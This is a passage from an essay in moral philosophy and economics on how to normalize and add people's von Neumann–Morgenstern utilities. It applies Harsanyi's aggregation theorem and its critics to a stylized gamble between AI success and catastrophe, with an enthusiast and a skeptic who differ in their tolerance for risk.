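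Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject Sen's and Sepielli's scales because they treat mirror images differently. Consider two people with tolerances of 20% and 80%. The first puts the status quo a fifth of the way down from success, and the second puts it a fifth of the way up from catastrophe. Sen's scale gives the more tolerant person 50% more weight, and Sepielli's gives the less tolerant person 50% more. The scales that fix the status quo at one end treat the two even less equally. Fixing catastrophe and the status quo gives the more tolerant person four times the weight, and fixing the status quo and success does the reverse. Anyone who accepts that mirror images should count equally has a reason to prefer equal ranges or equal variances. But someone who thinks that avoiding disaster matters more than reaching a great prize would reject that requirement.

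Equal variance also depends on how heavily each outcome counts in the calculation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would weight options by how likely the decision-maker thought them before seeing any evidence, which may give the three outcomes unequal weights. If success gets almost no weight, the variance depends on the gap between catastrophe and the status quo, and each person's implicit weight becomes proportional to 1/(1 − *t*). If catastrophe gets almost no weight, each person's implicit weight becomes proportional to 1/*t*. If the status quo gets almost none, everyone counts equally. Equal variance can therefore come arbitrarily close to any of the three scales that fix a pair of outcomes. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by someone who worked with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord on the problem, is less confident than their article, describing the joint search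 for a principled normalization as having "failed" in a certain sense.

### Scaling over the options instead of the outcomes

So far every scale has used the possible outcomes of the gamble. A society could instead use only the options it faces, which are the status quo and the gamble at a particular value of *r*. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call a normalization "narrow" if it is redone for each decision, as this one would be, and "broad" if it covers all the decisions someone might face.

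With only two options, a narrow normalization gives everyone the same utility gap between them. Each supporter of the gamble adds 1 to its total and each opponent subtracts 1, so the sum is a majority vote. One enthusiast and one skeptic tie at every catastrophe probability between 13.0% and 60%. At 14%, 101 skeptics outvote 100 enthusiasts, although on the reference scale each skeptic loses 0.01 from the gamble and each enthusiast gains 0.46.

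Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer broad normalizations partly because narrow ones can't reflect that more is at stake in a decision under some theories than under others. Using a narrow one can also lead us to choose A over B, B over C and C over A when each pair comes up separately. But to use a broad normalization, we need to know about many decisions besides the one at hand.

A recent proposal also leads to a majority vote here. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, derive a scale from six axioms about how far an option falls short of the best available one. They make everyone's utility range equal over the Pareto frontier, the set of options that society can't improve on for one person without making another worse off. When the enthusiast and the skeptic disagree about the gamble, both options are on the frontier, so each person's range is the difference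 between their utilities for the two options. If AI success were available for certain, everyone would prefer it to anything else and the frontier would shrink to that option. Gonczarowski and Segev exclude such cases because nobody's utility varies along the frontier.

### A hundredfold prize

Now suppose AI success would multiply consumption by 100 instead of 10. The enthusiast's gain rises from 9 to 99, and the skeptic's from 0.9 to 0.99. Their tolerances become 94.3% and 14.2%. The table gives the implicit weights (enthusiast first) and the social thresholds for both prizes.

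| What the scale makes equal | Weights, tenfold prize | Threshold | Weights, hundredfold prize | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from catastrophe to success | 1 and 1 | 36.5% | 1 and 1 | 54.2% |
| Gap from catastrophe to status quo | 2.50 and 1.15 | 45.2% | 17.5 and 1.17 | 89.3% |
| Gap from status quo to success | 1.67 and 7.67 | 21.4% | 1.06 and 7.06 | 24.6% |
| Variance over the three outcomes | 1.15 and 1.06 | 37.4% | 1.03 and 1.07 | 53.5% |

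The thresholds run from 21.4% to 45.2% with the tenfold prize and from 24.6% to 89.3% with the hundredfold prize. The two people have become only a little more willing to take risks on one side and much more willing on the other, and the choice of scale matters far more with the larger prize.

If the probability of catastrophe is 50%, the hundredfold gamble is worth 0.443 to the enthusiast and −0.358 to the skeptic on the reference scale, so their stakes are similar. If we fix the utilities of catastrophe and the status quo, we multiply these values by 17.5 and 1.17, which gives 7.75 and −0.42, so one enthusiast outweighs 18 skeptics. If we fix the utilities of the status quo and success instead, the values are 0.47 and −2.53, and one skeptic outweighs five enthusiasts. Neither change of scale alters anyone's preferences between lotteries.

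Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe the same effect with two moral theories. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. If we choose units so that the stakes are equal under both theories in worlds with one person, then in a world of billions the stakes are far larger under the total view, and it determines almost every decision. If we make the stakes equal in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every decision instead. Setting two scales equal at one point gives the advantage to whichever grows faster away from that point. The enthusiast's utility grows much faster than the skeptic's above the status quo, so if we make the difference in utility between catastrophe and the status quo equal for both, the enthusiast's advantage increases with the prize.

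The loss from catastrophe is 6 for both people, so fixing catastrophe and the status quo gives each person a weight of 1 + gain/6. This weight has no upper limit for the enthusiast, reaching 167.5 with a thousandfold prize, but it never exceeds 7/6 for the skeptic, whose gain never exceeds 1. Fixing the status quo and success gives a weight of 1 + 6/gain, which falls toward 1 for the enthusiast and 7 for the skeptic as the prize grows. The weights from equal variance stay within 15.5% of each other. As the prize grows without limit, the social threshold therefore approaches 100% if we fix catastrophe and the status quo, 57.1% if we fix catastrophe and success, 55.7% with equal variance, and 25% if we fix the status quo and success.

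Fixing the status quo and success can also produce extreme weights, in this case for very cautious people. If one person with a tolerance of 0.1% joins 100 enthusiasts with the tenfold prize, that person has a weight of 1,000 and lowers the threshold from 60% to 8.7%. If we fix catastrophe and the status quo instead, one person with a tolerance of 99.9% would raise the threshold of 100 skeptics from 13.0% to 90.9%. With catastrophe and success fixed, the same two people would move the thresholds only to 59.4% and 13.9%.

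Extreme weights also give people a reason to lie. Aziz points out that normalization stops people from gaining influence by multiplying all their reported utilities by a large number, but they can still misreport their tolerance. If the enthusiast claimed a tolerance of 99% instead of 60%, the threshold for the enthusiast and the skeptic would rise from 45.2% to 98.0% with catastrophe and the status quo fixed, and from 36.5% to 56.0% with catastrophe and success fixed. Bounded weights limit how much people can gain by lying but don't remove the incentive.

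### Making a dollar count equally at the poverty line

Economists often compare people by the value of an extra dollar. We can do this by choosing units that give everyone the same marginal utility of consumption at some level. In the running example, the enthusiast and the skeptic both have a marginal utility of 1 in the status quo, and adding their utilities on that scale gives a threshold of 9.9/21.9, or 45.2%. We get the same threshold by fixing the utilities of catastrophe and the status quo.

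The match comes from Jones's estimate of how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. Both people lose 6 units of utility in a catastrophe, measured in units of the marginal value of consumption, so setting their marginal utilities equal also makes their losses from death equal. If the skeptic would instead pay twice as much to avoid the same risk, the skeptic's loss would be 12 with marginal utility still at 1, and the threshold would be 35.5%. Fixing the utilities of catastrophe and the status quo would reduce that loss to 6 and give a threshold of 44.1%. This scale therefore leaves out the skeptic's greater willingness to pay for survival, which equal marginal utility includes.

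Fleurbaey and Zuber propose equalizing marginal utility at a poverty line. They argue mainly from the principle that moving a little consumption from someone above the line to someone below it should never make society worse off. Suppose an extra dollar at the line added less utility for the skeptic than for the enthusiast. If the skeptic were just below the line and the enthusiast just above it, a small transfer from the enthusiast to the skeptic would lower the sum of utilities. If the dollar added more for the skeptic, swapping their places would create the same problem. The principle can therefore hold for everyone only if marginal utilities are equal at the line. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that the principle, together with respect for unanimous preferences and a society that maximizes expected utility, leads to exactly this scale, provided that nobody likes risk in consumption.

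They also offer an argument that works even if some people like risk. It assumes that risk aversion is a burden, so that if everyone faces the same risk, a society whose members are less risk-averse is better off. It also assumes that at some level of consumption, adding another person to a society where everyone has that level makes things neither better nor worse. These assumptions require people's utility curves to meet at that level with the same slope. In the running example, the enthusiast's *c* − 1 and the skeptic's 1 − 1/*c* meet with the same slope at a consumption of 1, and the skeptic's curve is lower everywhere else. Someone who thinks that cautious people are no worse off than others would reject the first assumption.

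The result depends on where we draw the poverty line. The skeptic's marginal utility is 1/*c*², so it is 4 at half of status quo consumption. If the poverty line is there, we divide all the skeptic's utilities by 4, and the threshold for the tenfold prize rises from 45.2% to 55.2%. If the line is at twice status quo consumption, we multiply them by 4, and the threshold falls to 29.6%. A lower line gives the skeptic less influence over the AI gamble because all the skeptic's utilities, including that of death, are divided by marginal utility at the line, which is higher when the line is lower. Fleurbaey and Zuber designed their argument for the distribution of consumption, and it doesn't separately justify using this unit to compare losses of life.

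The choice of scale also matters once the risk is over. If AI success has arrived and society has 20 units of consumption to divide between the enthusiast and the skeptic, a scale with equal marginal utility at a consumption of 1 makes the sum highest when the skeptic gets 1 and the enthusiast gets 19, because an extra unit above 1 always adds more for the enthusiast. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that their scale brings everyone up to the poverty line whenever there is enough, and that above the line more risk-averse people get less. They regard the guarantee as an advantage over scales that fix two outcomes, which can leave some people in deep poverty while one person gets nearly everything.

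Fixing the status quo and success instead would make the skeptic's utilities count ten times as much, but the skeptic would still get only 3.16 of the 20 units. In an earlier version of their article, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2017) remark that when γ is constant, the more risk-averse person has the lower marginal utility at high enough consumption, whatever the normalization. On the log-welfare reading, the two people get the same welfare from any level of consumption, and an equal split would produce 4.61 units of welfare in total, compared with 2.94 from the division of 19 to 1.

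## Does Harsanyi's theorem justify adding these utilities?

Every scale so far rests on the assumption that society should add people's vNM utilities. The best-known argument for adding them is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Earlier utilitarians said little about why one should add. Jeremy Bentham told legislators to sum the good and bad effects of an act on each person, but, as Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, he gave no reason for summing rather than combining the effects some other way.

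### What the theorem proves

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises. The first is that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms. The second, called social rationality, is that society's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too. The third, called ex ante Pareto, is that society is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is, and prefers lottery A to lottery B if at least one person does and nobody prefers B to A.

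Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the conclusion as follows. Take any vNM utility function *V* for society and any vNM functions *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ for its members. Then there are numbers *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and *b* such that, for every outcome *x*,

*V*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b*,

and we can choose the weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ so that all of them are positive. Harsanyi's original version used only the part of the Pareto premise about indifference, which allows weights of zero or less.

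Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why this is true with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like coconuts least. Ann might get an apple instead, and Bob a strawberry. Compare two coin flips. In one, either both get the fruit they prefer or both get coconuts. In the other, exactly one of them gets the preferred fruit, and the coin decides who. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so neither cares which lottery society picks. By ex ante Pareto, society doesn't care either. If we set society's utility to 0 when both get coconuts, its indifference means that

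*V*(apple, strawberry) = *V*(apple, coconut) + *V*(coconut, strawberry).

When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann has anything at stake, so society must rank the lotteries as she does. *V*(apple, coconut) is therefore Ann's utility from an apple multiplied by some weight, and the same reasoning applies to Bob. Adding the two terms gives the weighted sum. (Someone who cares about equality might still prefer the coin flip that treats Ann and Bob alike, and would have to reject one of the premises.)

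This proof assumes that Ann's fruit and Bob's fruit can vary separately, but AI success or catastrophe affects everyone at once. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023) gives a more general proof, which uses the fact that expected utility is linear in the probabilities. If we move probability between outcomes without changing anyone's expected utility, then by ex ante Pareto, society's expected utility doesn't change either. A linear function that stays the same whenever certain other linear functions all stay the same must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

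### The theorem leaves the weights open

The theorem holds whatever scale we choose for each person. If we multiply all the skeptic's utilities by ten and divide the skeptic's weight by ten, the social ranking stays the same. For a fixed set of people and outcomes, relative utilitarianism, equal variance and equal marginal utility at the poverty line all add vNM utilities with positive weights, so they all satisfy Harsanyi's premises. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one to another. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian".

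We can always multiply each person's utility by their weight and treat the result as their new utility, so that social welfare is an unweighted sum. But we can find the right scales only if we already know how society ranks the options.

Doubling all of the skeptic's utilities may just change the unit, like measuring a table in half-meters, in which case we should halve the skeptic's weight to compensate. Or it may mean that everything matters twice as much to the skeptic, in which case the decision may change. The numbers are the same in both cases. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, argues that rules for comparing distributions of welfare should therefore apply to quantities such as 2 utils, not to bare numbers such as 2. This distinguishes real changes in welfare from changes of unit. In Harsanyi's theorem, a single weight both converts a person's units and sets how much the person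 counts, and the premises don't determine how much of the weight serves each purpose.

Other theorems avoid the gap by assuming more. In *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas begin with a single ranking that includes comparisons between people as well as within each life. This ranking fully determines society's ranking, and they do not need to assume that society maximizes expected utility. But anyone applying their theorem to the enthusiast and the skeptic would first have to compare what AI success is worth to each.

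### What follows for the AI gamble

A direct argument gives everything the theorem implies about the AI gamble. Both people prefer success to the status quo and the status quo to catastrophe, so society does too. Since society also obeys the vNM axioms, it has its own tolerance, the social threshold. Society must accept the gamble when the probability of catastrophe is below 13.0%, because both people want it, and refuse it above 60%, because neither does. The social threshold therefore lies between 13.0% and 60%.

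The premises imply nothing more than this. If catastrophe has utility 0 and success has utility 1, the expected utility of any lottery over the three outcomes is

P(success) + (1 − *t*) × P(status quo),

which is linear in *t*. So if the enthusiast and the skeptic both prefer one lottery to another, anyone with a tolerance between theirs does too. A society with a threshold of 14%, 37% or 59% would never go against a unanimous preference, and it would satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises.

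With only two people, each threshold corresponds to one ratio of weights. A society with a threshold of 30%, for example, must count the skeptic 1.77 times as much as the enthusiast on the 0-to-1 scale. With a third person, different weights can give the same threshold. A moderate with γ = 1, for instance, gains ln 10, or 2.30, from success and loses 6 from catastrophe, so the moderate's tolerance is 27.7%. On the 0-to-1 scale, the moderate's utility function is exactly 31.3% of the enthusiast's plus 68.7% of the skeptic's, so we can move weight from the moderate to the other two in those proportions without changing how society ranks any lottery.

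| Enthusiast's weight | Moderate's weight | Skeptic's weight | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 33.6% |
| 1.31 | 0 | 1.69 | 33.6% |
| 0.69 | 2 | 0.31 | 33.6% |
| 1.63 | −1 | 2.37 | 33.6% |

In the last row the moderate counts negatively, and yet society makes the same choices as when everyone counts equally.

The weights are unique only if Independent Prospects holds, which requires that for each person there be two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. If only the enthusiast and the skeptic are counted, the condition holds. At a catastrophe probability of 60%, the enthusiast is indifferent between the gamble and the status quo, while the skeptic prefers the status quo. At 13.0%, the skeptic is indifferent and the enthusiast prefers the gamble. Adding the moderate violates the condition, because the difference in expected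 utility between any two lotteries is linear in *t*, so if it is zero for both the enthusiast and the skeptic, it is zero for the moderate too. Any three people would violate it, since three outcomes allow only two independent utility functions.

We could restore Independent Prospects by adding outcomes that affect people separately, such as one in which AI makes only the moderate rich. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk see nothing wrong with this, because ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible. Each social ranking would then have a unique set of weights, but the theorem would still not determine which ranking to adopt.

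These extra outcomes also make the Pareto premise more demanding. Hosoya points out that when a lottery affects only one person, society must have exactly that person's attitude to risk. Society would have to approve a gamble with a 59% chance of killing the enthusiast and a 41% chance of multiplying their consumption by ten. Hosoya thinks that people who act for society should be more careful than they are with their own affairs, and the Pareto premise rules out this extra caution.

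### Whose attitude to risk would an impartial observer adopt?

Harsanyi had another argument for adding utilities, which he first sketched in 1953. In it, an observer has an equal chance of becoming each member of society. The observer obeys the vNM axioms, even for lotteries over whom they will become. They also follow the acceptance principle, so when they imagine being a particular person, they adopt that person's preferences between lotteries. By Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem, such an observer ranks policies by the average of people's vNM utilities, each on a scale that reflects how the observer compares different people's lives. Harsanyi conceded that his axioms allow observers to compare lives differently, but he thought they would agree if they knew enough about people's psychology, biology and culture.

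Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, distinguish two kinds of risk in Harsanyi's thought experiment. "Accidents of birth" decide whom the observer becomes, and the observer faces that risk as themselves. "Life chances" are risks people face within their own lives. Suppose two people would be equally well off with some good and equally badly off without it, but one is more comfortable with risk. An observer might prefer to face a coin flip for the good as that person. Harsanyi's observer can't have this preference, because Harsanyi's axioms treat every risk as if the observer alone faced it.

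This rules out the log-welfare reading of the running example, on which the enthusiast and the skeptic are equally well off whenever they have the same consumption. An observer who accepts that reading is indifferent between being the enthusiast and being the skeptic at any given level of consumption. By the vNM axioms, the observer can swap one for the other inside any lottery, so each lottery over consumption is equally good whichever person the observer becomes. By the acceptance principle, the enthusiast and the skeptic would then have the same preferences between lotteries, but they don't. Harsanyi's observer must therefore conclude that one is better off than the other at some level of consumption, even if only their choices between gambles distinguish them.

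Grant and colleagues weaken the axioms so that the observer can treat the two kinds of risk differently. If *z*ᵢ is the chance of becoming person *i* and *U*ᵢ is that person's expected utility, their observer maximizes

*z*₁φ₁(*U*₁) + *z*₂φ₂(*U*₂) + …,

where each φᵢ is an increasing function that may be curved. They prove that the observer uses the same φ for everyone only if they don't mind which person faces similar risks. The functions are straight lines, as Harsanyi requires, only if the observer is also indifferent between accidents of birth and life chances.

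On the log-welfare reading, φ would turn each person's expected utility into the welfare of a certain outcome they find equally good. At a catastrophe probability of 30%, the enthusiast finds the gamble as good as a certain consumption of 5.5, which has a welfare of ln 5.5, or 1.70. The skeptic's expected utility is −1.17, which is also the skeptic's welfare if we assume that utility and welfare are equal below the status quo. The total is then 0.53, compared with 3.33 when we add the utilities. The social threshold falls from 45.2% to 35.4%. Both people keep their own tolerances, but society's ranking of lotteries no longer obeys expected-utility theory.

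### Does the sum add welfare?

Even if we accept all of Harsanyi's premises, it's unclear that the theorem supports utilitarianism, which is a view about adding welfare. Sen objected that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" and so doesn't show that social welfare is the sum of such utilities. Weymark put the objection in mathematical form, pointing out that the vNM axioms concern only how people rank lotteries and that many functions besides expected utility represent the same ranking.

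For example, replace each person's expected utility *U* with *e*^*U*. This changes nobody's ranking of any lottery, since a higher *U* always gives a higher *e*^*U*. But exponentials turn sums into products:

*e*^(*U*₁ + *U*₂) = *e*^*U*₁ × *e*^*U*₂.

At a catastrophe probability of 30%, the gamble is worth *e*^4.5, or 90, to the enthusiast and *e*^(−1.17), or 0.31, to the skeptic. The product is 27.9. The status quo is worth 1 to each, so its product is 1, and society still accepts the gamble. We can describe this society as maximizing a sum or a product, and we can't tell from its choices which description is correct. If *e*^*U* were the true measure of welfare, Harsanyi would have shown that society should multiply welfare.

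On the log-welfare reading, a sum of utilities can also differ greatly from a sum of welfare. As welfare rises, the enthusiast's utility function gets steeper and the skeptic's gets flatter, so after AI success, a small gain in welfare adds ten times that amount to the enthusiast's utility and a tenth of it to the skeptic's. Adding their utilities therefore gives the enthusiast's extra welfare a hundred times the weight of the skeptic's, although they are equally well off.

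Even if the objection is right, a society that satisfies the theorem's premises must choose as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of vNM utilities, whatever those utilities measure. But if they don't measure welfare, we can't use facts about welfare to set the weights, and we have less reason to accept the premises.

### Harsanyi and Broome identify the two

Harsanyi saw no difference between vNM utility and welfare. In his view, if Sen agreed to evaluate policies by a weighted sum of vNM utilities but refused to call them welfare, this would be an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" to hide that Sen was a utilitarian. Sen had already suggested, in an imaginary dialogue, that his own numbers for welfare came from introspection and that Harsanyi's comparisons between people presumably did too. Ng (1999) agrees with Harsanyi, arguing that vNM utility and welfare are the same apart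 from their zero point.

Broome states Bernoulli's hypothesis more precisely as the claim that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another if and only if it gives the person at least as much expected welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome finds this implausible at first sight. The hypothesis implies that a gamble with a 50% chance of doubling your welfare and a 50% chance of losing all of it is as good for you as keeping what you have.

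An indirect argument for the hypothesis uses a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Combined with Harsanyi's premises, this principle implies that everyone's utility is the same function of welfare, so everyone must have the same attitude to risk in welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find this unanimity incredible, but if there must be one attitude for everyone, neutrality seems the least arbitrary.

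The enthusiast and the skeptic show how impartiality forces this. Suppose again that equal consumption means equal welfare. Then if one of them consumes 4 and the other 1, the outcome should be equally good whoever gets the 4. Going from 1 to 4 adds 3 to the enthusiast's utility and 0.75 to the skeptic's, so the skeptic's weight must be four times the enthusiast's. If the larger amount is 9 instead, the gains are 8 and 0.89, so the skeptic's weight must be nine times the enthusiast's. No fixed weights satisfy both requirements.

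A defender of Bernoulli's hypothesis can respond in two ways. One is to deny that equal consumption means equal welfare. AI success would then benefit the enthusiast 1.5 times as much as catastrophe would harm them, but the skeptic only 0.15 times as much. The hypothesis explains each person's ratio but doesn't compare one person's welfare with the other's. The social threshold is 45.2% if catastrophe is equally bad for both, and 21.4% if success is equally good for both.

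The other response is that people can be wrong about what is good for them. Broome and Greaves both state Harsanyi's theorem in terms of which lotteries are better for a person, not which ones the person prefers. On the log-welfare reading, the gamble is good for either person when the probability of catastrophe is below 27.7%. At 20% the skeptic refuses a gamble that would be good for them, and at 50% the enthusiast wants one that would be bad for them. The two people's interests then don't conflict, but the utilities society adds are no longer the ones that describe their choices.

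In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse identified. But he does not think this feature gives a compelling moral reason to treat the sizes of utility differences as meaningful. Another of Broome's proposals gives them meaning, but only by adding a ranking of strength of preference to the vNM axioms.

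### Greaves denies that there is anything to confuse

Sen's objection assumes that welfare already has a precise size, which vNM utility might fail to match. Greaves disputes this by comparing welfare to the size of cubic boxes. Everyone can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves thinks that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate, at least before the 1940s. People knew that some lives were better than others, but nothing settled exactly how much better.

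On this view, Harsanyi proposed a precise meaning for a vague word rather than mistaking one quantity for another. He then showed that utilitarianism is true under that meaning if his premises hold. Greaves compares this to the choice physicists faced after Einstein between using "mass" for rest mass, which is the same at every speed, and using it for relativistic mass, which grows with speed.

Greaves knows of only three ways to measure amounts of welfare without starting from vNM utility: counting the steps between distinguishable levels of happiness, finding a physical scale for happiness in the brain, or adding up separate parts of a good life, such as health and education. All three depend on doubtful assumptions. Greaves also argues that vNM utility fits our use of the word "welfare" better than a physical scale would, because it comes from judgments about how much outcomes matter.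 There may be many brain states between two levels of happiness that we regard as almost equally good, so a physical scale could place those levels far apart.

A new definition of welfare must still fit the platitudes we already accept about it. One of Greaves's own examples is that $100 improves a person's welfare more if they are very poor than if they are comfortably off. The skeptic's utility function fits this, since going from a consumption of 1 to 2 adds 0.5 and going from 9 to 10 adds only 0.011. The enthusiast's doesn't, because each of these increases adds 1. So defining welfare as vNM utility makes the word more precise for the skeptic, but seems to change its meaning for the enthusiast. Greaves could reply that the enthusiast is very unusual, or that their choices are a poor guide to what is good for them.

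Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted sum and sets the choice of weights aside. Deciding what "twice as much welfare" means for one person doesn't establish that we can add that person's welfare to someone else's. We can add lengths because laying two rods end to end gives a longer rod. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, argues that adding welfare requires a similarly natural way of combining the things that have it. He considers combining parts of a life over time, or whole lives side by side or one after another.

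### Fleurbaey and Mongin start from a utilitarian

Fleurbaey and Mongin agree with Sen that we need a concept of welfare that doesn't depend on vNM utility, but they argue that Harsanyi's premises then imply that the two match. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes without risk by total welfare, and they assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies social rationality and ex ante Pareto. If people's welfare can vary independently, each person's welfare must then be one of their vNM utility functions.

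Suppose two skeptics' welfare is the logarithm of their consumption. A utilitarian is then indifferent between giving one of them 1 and the other 4, and giving both 2, because total welfare is 1.39 in each case. By Harsanyi's premises, however, society must add their vNM utilities, and it must weight them equally because it doesn't matter which skeptic gets the 4. The total is 0.75 for the unequal split and 1 for the equal one, so society must prefer the equal split. The utilitarian therefore has to give up either the assumption that welfare is logarithmic or one of the premises. With two enthusiasts, society must instead prefer the unequal split, because its total utility is 3 and that of the equal split is only 2.

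Someone who isn't a utilitarian can reject this argument. A prioritarian, who thinks a gain in welfare matters more if it goes to someone worse off, can say that the two skeptics have logarithmic welfare while still preferring the equal split. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept this limit. They aim to answer Sen's objection, not to prove utilitarianism, and their result also doesn't determine people's weights.

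Their argument depends on outcomes in which one person's welfare changes while another's stays the same. The AI gamble has no such outcomes, since everyone prospers or dies together. Any measure of welfare that puts its three outcomes in the right order gives the same ranking of total welfare. We can add such outcomes by considering how society might divide consumption, as in the example with two skeptics. Hosoya proves a similar result for strength of preference, and gives an example in which the result fails because the two people's shares must always add up to the same total. He finds it paradoxical that two such different quantities must coincide, and he blames the Pareto premise.

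Greaves rejects the whole approach, arguing that if "well-being" has no precise size to begin with, the utilitarian in Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument has nothing definite to add up, and their symbols for welfare are "just so much uninterpreted mathematics".

Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would say that Harsanyi's premises are irrelevant to utilitarianism, but they allow that someone might reject the premises. The log-welfare reading gives a utilitarian a reason to reject them. At a catastrophe probability of 40%, the gamble has an expected utility of 3 for each of two enthusiasts, so both want it, but it lowers each one's expected welfare by 1.02. A utilitarian who cares about expected welfare would refuse the gamble against the wishes of everyone involved, and would therefore reject ex ante Pareto.

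## Is it fair to give everyone the same utility range?

Harsanyi's premises allow any positive weights, so a society that accepts them must still choose the weights. Economists have most often tried to justify relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utility from 0 to 1. This scale gives the enthusiast and the skeptic equal weight and sets the social threshold at 36.5%. Karni and Weymark list six earlier derivations of the rule from axioms, although one relies on a result that has a counterexample. Some derivations relax the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem, and others start from a view about how to treat people impartially.

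### Relaxing Arrow's conditions

Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking satisfies a short list of modest conditions. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of any two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two, so it can't reflect how strongly people prefer one to the other.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example to show what is wrong with giving everyone the same utility range. An official must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the children prefer the first option, and an official who knew only their rankings might choose it. To see how little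 the extra toy matters to those four, we have to compare it with other outcomes, such as one of them dying.

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weaken Arrow's condition so that the strength of preferences can count. In their version, a change in people's preferences about an option must leave society's ranking of the other options unchanged only if that option is redundant. An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the other options that everyone finds exactly as good. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with weakened versions of Arrow's other conditions and a continuity condition. Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences.

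Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation that starts from a social planner's choices. A planner whose threshold for the AI gamble is 30%, for example, must be counting the skeptic 1.77 times as much as the enthusiast on the 0-to-1 scale. Börgers and Choo impose three conditions on such ratios:

- The ratio for two people depends only on those two people's preferences. This stops the planner from giving someone extra weight because their views are unusual.
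- The ratio stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant outcomes. With enough variety in people's possible preferences, this gives each person a fixed weight, so the planner can't count someone less for having bad taste.
- The planner treats everyone alike, which makes the fixed weights equal.

Börgers and Choo call their approach "positive, not normative". They offer the conditions as a possible description of a planner's choices and don't ask whether the conditions are fair or whether any real planner satisfies them. Their proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people.

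### Whose best outcome happens

Another group of derivations assumes that it doesn't matter whose best outcome society brings about. *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal 2000) considers how to divide a society's resources. Its key axiom is that people agree that giving everything to one person is equally bad, whoever that person is. Let *M* be a person's utility from having everything, with the utility of having nothing set to zero. If one person has everything, the social total is that person's weight multiplied by *M*. This total must be the same whoever has everything, so each person's weight is proportional to 1/*M*.

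Suppose that AI success gives the enthusiast and the skeptic 20 units of consumption to divide, and that anyone who gets nothing dies. In the original utility units, having all 20 is worth 25 to the enthusiast and 6.95 to the skeptic. With weights of 1/25 and 1/6.95, the threshold for a gamble on an equal split is 30.7%. This is lower than 36.5% because the enthusiast would get far more from a second ten units of consumption than the skeptic would.

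Karni's 1998 derivation, which Karni and Weymark summarize, assumes that two people are equally well off if each has the same probability of getting their own best outcome and otherwise gets their worst. Society must then be indifferent when two people trade places that are equally good in this sense. In the running example, the assumption implies that the enthusiast's life in the status quo is only as good as a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of death would be for the skeptic. The skeptic would therefore be much better off than the enthusiast today, although both consume the same amount.

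Peitler and Schlag derive equal weights without assuming anything about well-being. Their proof adds a hypothetical outcome for each person that is best for that person and worst for everyone else. If the rule ignores people's identities and the names of the outcomes, society must be indifferent between these outcomes, so everyone must have the same weight on the 0-to-1 scale. This indifference makes sense if the only information available is people's preferences between lotteries. Knowing that one person's best outcome would transform their life and another's would barely improve theirs would be a reason to treat the two differently.

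### Strength of preference as a probability

Karni and Weymark add a single axiom to Harsanyi's premises, and it depends on a way of measuring strength of preference. For any lottery *p*, find the mixture of a person's best and worst outcomes that the person finds equally good, and write Φ(*p*) for its probability of the best outcome. The strength of the person's preference for *p* over *q* is

Φ(*p*) − Φ(*q*).

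If the probability of catastrophe is 30%, the enthusiast prefers the AI gamble to the status quo with a strength of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The skeptic prefers the status quo with a strength of 0.87 − 0.70 = 0.17. Karni and Weymark also describe these numbers as prices. The enthusiast would give up as much as 30 percentage points of the chance of success to get the gamble instead of the status quo.

Their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. When the probability of catastrophe is 36.5%, the enthusiast prefers the gamble and the skeptic prefers the status quo, each with a strength of 0.235. The axiom therefore makes 36.5% the social threshold.

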